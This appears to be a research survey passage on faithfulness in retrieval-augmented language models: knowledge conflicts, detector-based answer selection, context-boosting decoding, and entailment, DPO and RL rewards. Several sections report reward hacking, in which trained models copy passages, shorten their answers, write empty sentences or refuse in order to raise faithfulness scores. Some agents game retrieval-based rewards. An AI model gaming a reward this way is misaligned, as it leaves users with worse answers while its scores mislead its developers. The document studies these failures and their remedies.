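A big advantage of planted errors is that the researchers know exactly what is false. With real pages, someone has to find the errors first, and it isn't always clear that they are errors. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) divides facts into static ones, such as a person's birthplace; temporal ones, which change over time, such as the name of a country's president; and disputable ones, where several answers are defensible. A document can disagree with a model on a temporal fact because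 either the document or the model is out of date.

The hardest problem for the view that models should correct their documents is that a true document can look false to a model trained before it was written. To a model trained before an election, a true article that names the new president looks much like one of ConFiQA's edited passages. If the model rejects the edited passage only because it remembers a different name, it will reject the true article too. A person would check the date and the publisher, but a bare passage with one name swapped includes neither.

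*ClashEval* includes correct passages that a model should accept, and its news questions cover events from 2023 and 2024. But GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without the article, which suggests that it mostly had no firm answer of its own for the article to contradict. A better test would use facts that have changed since the model's training. For each fact, it would pair a dated report of the change with an equally polished false report from a less reliable source, and check whether the model accepts the true report and questions the false one.

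## Using faithfulness scores to choose answers and train models

A developer can use a detector to pick the best of several answers or to reward a model during training. A third method raises the probability of words from the context while the model writes. All three can make answers more faithful, but a model can also get a better score by copying its documents or saying very little.

### Choosing among several answers

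Selection leaves the model unchanged. The system generates several answers to a request, runs the detector on each and keeps the one with the fewest flags. Niu and colleagues tried this on RAGTruth's 450 test inputs with their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B detector, choosing between two models' responses each time. These are the shares of chosen responses that contained a hallucination:

| Rule | Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
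|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 52.4% | 9.8% |
| Choose the response with fewer flagged spans | 41.1% | 5.6% |
| Accept only a response with no flags | 19.3% (328 inputs answered) | 4.8% (448 answered) |

With the weaker pair, the drop in the rate of flawed responses from 41.1% to 19.3% comes entirely from leaving inputs unanswered. Both rules choose an unflagged response when there is one, so they differ only on the 122 inputs where the detector flagged both responses and only the looser rule gives an answer. The published rates imply about 185 flawed responses under the looser rule and 63 under the stricter one, so nearly all of the 122 extra responses were flawed. Rejecting them was correct, but it would leave those users without an answer.

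Niu and colleagues suggest generating more candidates, which would fill some of the gaps but also make it more likely that a wrong answer passes. The detector missed about 19% of flawed responses. If a model got a question wrong ten times and the misses were independent, at least one of the ten answers would pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.807^10). The test also favoured the detector, which was trained on the same annotators' labels for responses from the same 2023 models.

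### Favouring words from the context

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Context-Fidelity Boosting, by Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, adds a bonus to the logit of each token that occurs in the context. In the paper's illustration, the context is about "Paris 2024" but the model favours "Tokyo". If the model gave "Tokyo" a probability of 60%, "Paris" 30% and everything else 10%, a bonus of 1 would multiply the odds of "Paris" by about 2.7, raising its probability to 54% and lowering that of "Tokyo" to 40%.

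The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. A second version compares the model's predictions with and without the context and sets the bonus to

δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) · D,

where D measures how much the two predictions differ, from 0 to 1. The third version also gives larger bonuses to tokens that the model is attending to or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

With Mistral-7B, the third version answered 60.1% of questions correctly when the passage agreed with what the model already knew, compared with 48.3% for the best rival decoding method. When a false answer was swapped into the passage, the fixed bonus scored 36.1%, compared with 73.8% for ADACAD, a rival method that also suppresses what the model would have written without the passage. The main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much the bonus improves on it. Large bonuses made news summaries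 worse.

A bonus for individual words can't ensure that the model combines them correctly. In RAGTruth's ultrasound example, the right and wrong ranges of weeks are both in the passage, so both get a bonus. The method also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Entailment as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a detector scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with a T5 model that had already learned to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Added up over a whole summary, their reward is

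(1 − α) log P(entailment) − α log(π / π₀),

where P(entailment) is a classifier's probability that the article entails the summary, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the summary. The second term, called a KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting too far from the original. The researchers tried two weights for it:

| | Original model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
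|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds the summary entailed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find its content salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length, in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, human ratings improved by almost as many points as the classifier's scores, so the summaries did become more faithful. But roughly 38% of the summaries passed the classifier and were judged unfaithful by the human raters. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title for a man whose job the article didn't mention. The classifier accepted most of these, so training didn't teach the model to stop making them.

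The model also became less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had substituted something broader, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". This may be a reasonable tradeoff in a one-sentence summary, and the raters preferred the new content. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further, cutting its summaries to half the length of the reference summaries despite the penalty.

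### Training on pairs and on answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A detector can rank the pairs, but Bi and colleagues didn't need one for Context-DPO. They used the false passages in ConFiQA, preferring the response that followed the passage and rejecting the one that gave the true answer. The loss for each pair is

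−log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β a setting that controls drift from the original model. The loss falls as the new model favours w over l more strongly than the original did.

After training, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 69.7% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions, up from 35.8%. On a different set of questions with swapped answers, the rate rose from 60.7% to 98.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the ConFiQA rate to only 36.9%.

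Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, with passages that GPT-4o wrote from known facts. Some questions need several facts, and some passages contain distracting or false material. The model writes a long answer and then a short one, and can earn three points:

1. The short answer matches the answer key.
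2. The model can get the right short answer from its own long answer, without seeing the passage.
3. The response follows the required format.

The model earns the second point for an informative long answer, which is judged without a detector. MiniCheck, which was not part of the reward, then checked the trained model's writing. For Llama 3 8B, the share of responses with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4% on news summaries and from 58.5% to 64.9% on long answers to questions. Rewarding only correct short answers led the model to paste in fragments of the passage instead of writing. Its quality rating was then 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method and 64.3 before training.

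One of the paper's examples of success is less convincing, because a strict annotator might well prefer the untrained model's reply. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B replied that the passages didn't specify. The trained model found a sitcom scene in which a character shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested that this might be a common Greek expression.

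Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), the smallest of three Qwen3 models improved at its task with such a reward, but the faithfulness score for its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both task performance and faithfulness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that rewarding only the final answer increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers.

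*MedAgent-R1* (2026) therefore rewards a correct medical answer only if the cited evidence supports the claims. An agent that searches for its own evidence can also exploit a faithfulness reward by retrieving very little, which leaves it with less evidence to account for, or by retrieving so much that something is bound to support its claims. The system has separate rewards to discourage each tactic.

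### When the reward pays for copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured what happens when a model trains directly on a faithfulness score. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B considered supported. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
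|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

A sentence is "empty" if the detector accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

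Plain reinforcement learning nearly maximised the reward but made the answers much worse. They shrank to 14 words and were mostly copied. Adding a KL penalty, the usual way to prevent this, kept copying at its level before training but more than doubled refusals. Penalising copying directly made the model refuse most questions.

Copying pays because copied sentences are nearly always supported. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, s_c the share of those with support, and s_a the share of the model's own sentences with support, the reward is

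R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

According to the human labels in RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that copies 80% of its sentences instead of 20% raises its faithfulness score from 90% to 96%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the problem because it computes one advantage for a whole response. In a high-scoring answer, it therefore reinforces copied sentences as much as well-supported original ones.

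### Credit for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives no credit to a sentence that is copied, empty or unsupported. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words are in exact matches of five or more words. Any other sentence earns

1 − ln p / ln 0.5,

where p is the detector's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 0.58 at 75% and 1 at 100%. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the eight answers sampled for the question, so a good sentence gains even if the rest of its answer is bad.

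The researchers tested four models on five datasets, three of which weren't used in training. A judge model that wasn't part of the reward found unsupported claims in fewer of the models' own sentences, with a median drop of 38%. The models also wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. On one of the unseen datasets, human annotators found that the share of unsupported sentences from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a reduction of 25%, compared with 38% in the judge's figures for the same model and dataset.

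A developer who chose between the methods by their reward would have picked the worse one. Averaged over all the tests, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scored 92.7% and Authored-Sentence Credit scored 90.6%. But two judge models that compared whole answers preferred the untrained models' answers to those from models trained with the KL penalty, and rated the Authored-Sentence Credit answers about equal to the untrained models' answers.

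The method makes models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. Adding examples of abstention to the training data might help, but Zhang and colleagues, who built the pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, found that more examples of answering led to more unsupported answers, and more examples of abstaining led to more needless refusals. When the two kinds came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking for missing evidence.

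### Copying on purpose

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) encourage copying instead of treating it as cheating. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, they argue that a model should quote as much as it can because a quoted passage is its own evidence. They filtered candidate responses with MiniCheck, another detector and other tests, then used DPO with only 365 training examples to train models to prefer responses with a lot of copied text.

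Quotation may be right for a lawyer looking up a clause, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits such uses. But a quotation can still mislead if the document qualifies it elsewhere. The evidence that copying prevents errors is also limited. Long and colleagues observed that the models in RAGTruth that copied more hallucinated less, but there are only six models, and the better ones may have copied more and hallucinated less without the copying being the cause.

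### Training models to accept false documents

Long and colleagues report that their version of Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on *FaithEval*'s counterfactual task, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO. Answers to this task count as correct when they agree with invented evidence, so their model almost always repeated the false claim. Si and colleagues got only 37.5% for Context-DPO with the same base model, so these scores must depend heavily on the setup.

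All three projects tested their models on false passages and counted agreement with the passages as success. Bi et al. and Si et al. also found that their models kept most of their factual knowledge after training, but they tested this without supplying a document. A model could pass that test and still repeat a misprinted drug dose from a leaflet, which *ClashEval* would count as a failure.

Models can rely too heavily on their prompts even without this training. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were generally worse at resisting misleading examples in their prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56%.

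The pairs in Context-DPO train a model to choose between the passage's answer and the true one. Neither response gives the passage's claim with a warning that it may be wrong. A developer building a search assistant could add a response like that as the preferred one. They could also add examples where the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, so that the model doesn't learn to dispute everything it reads.
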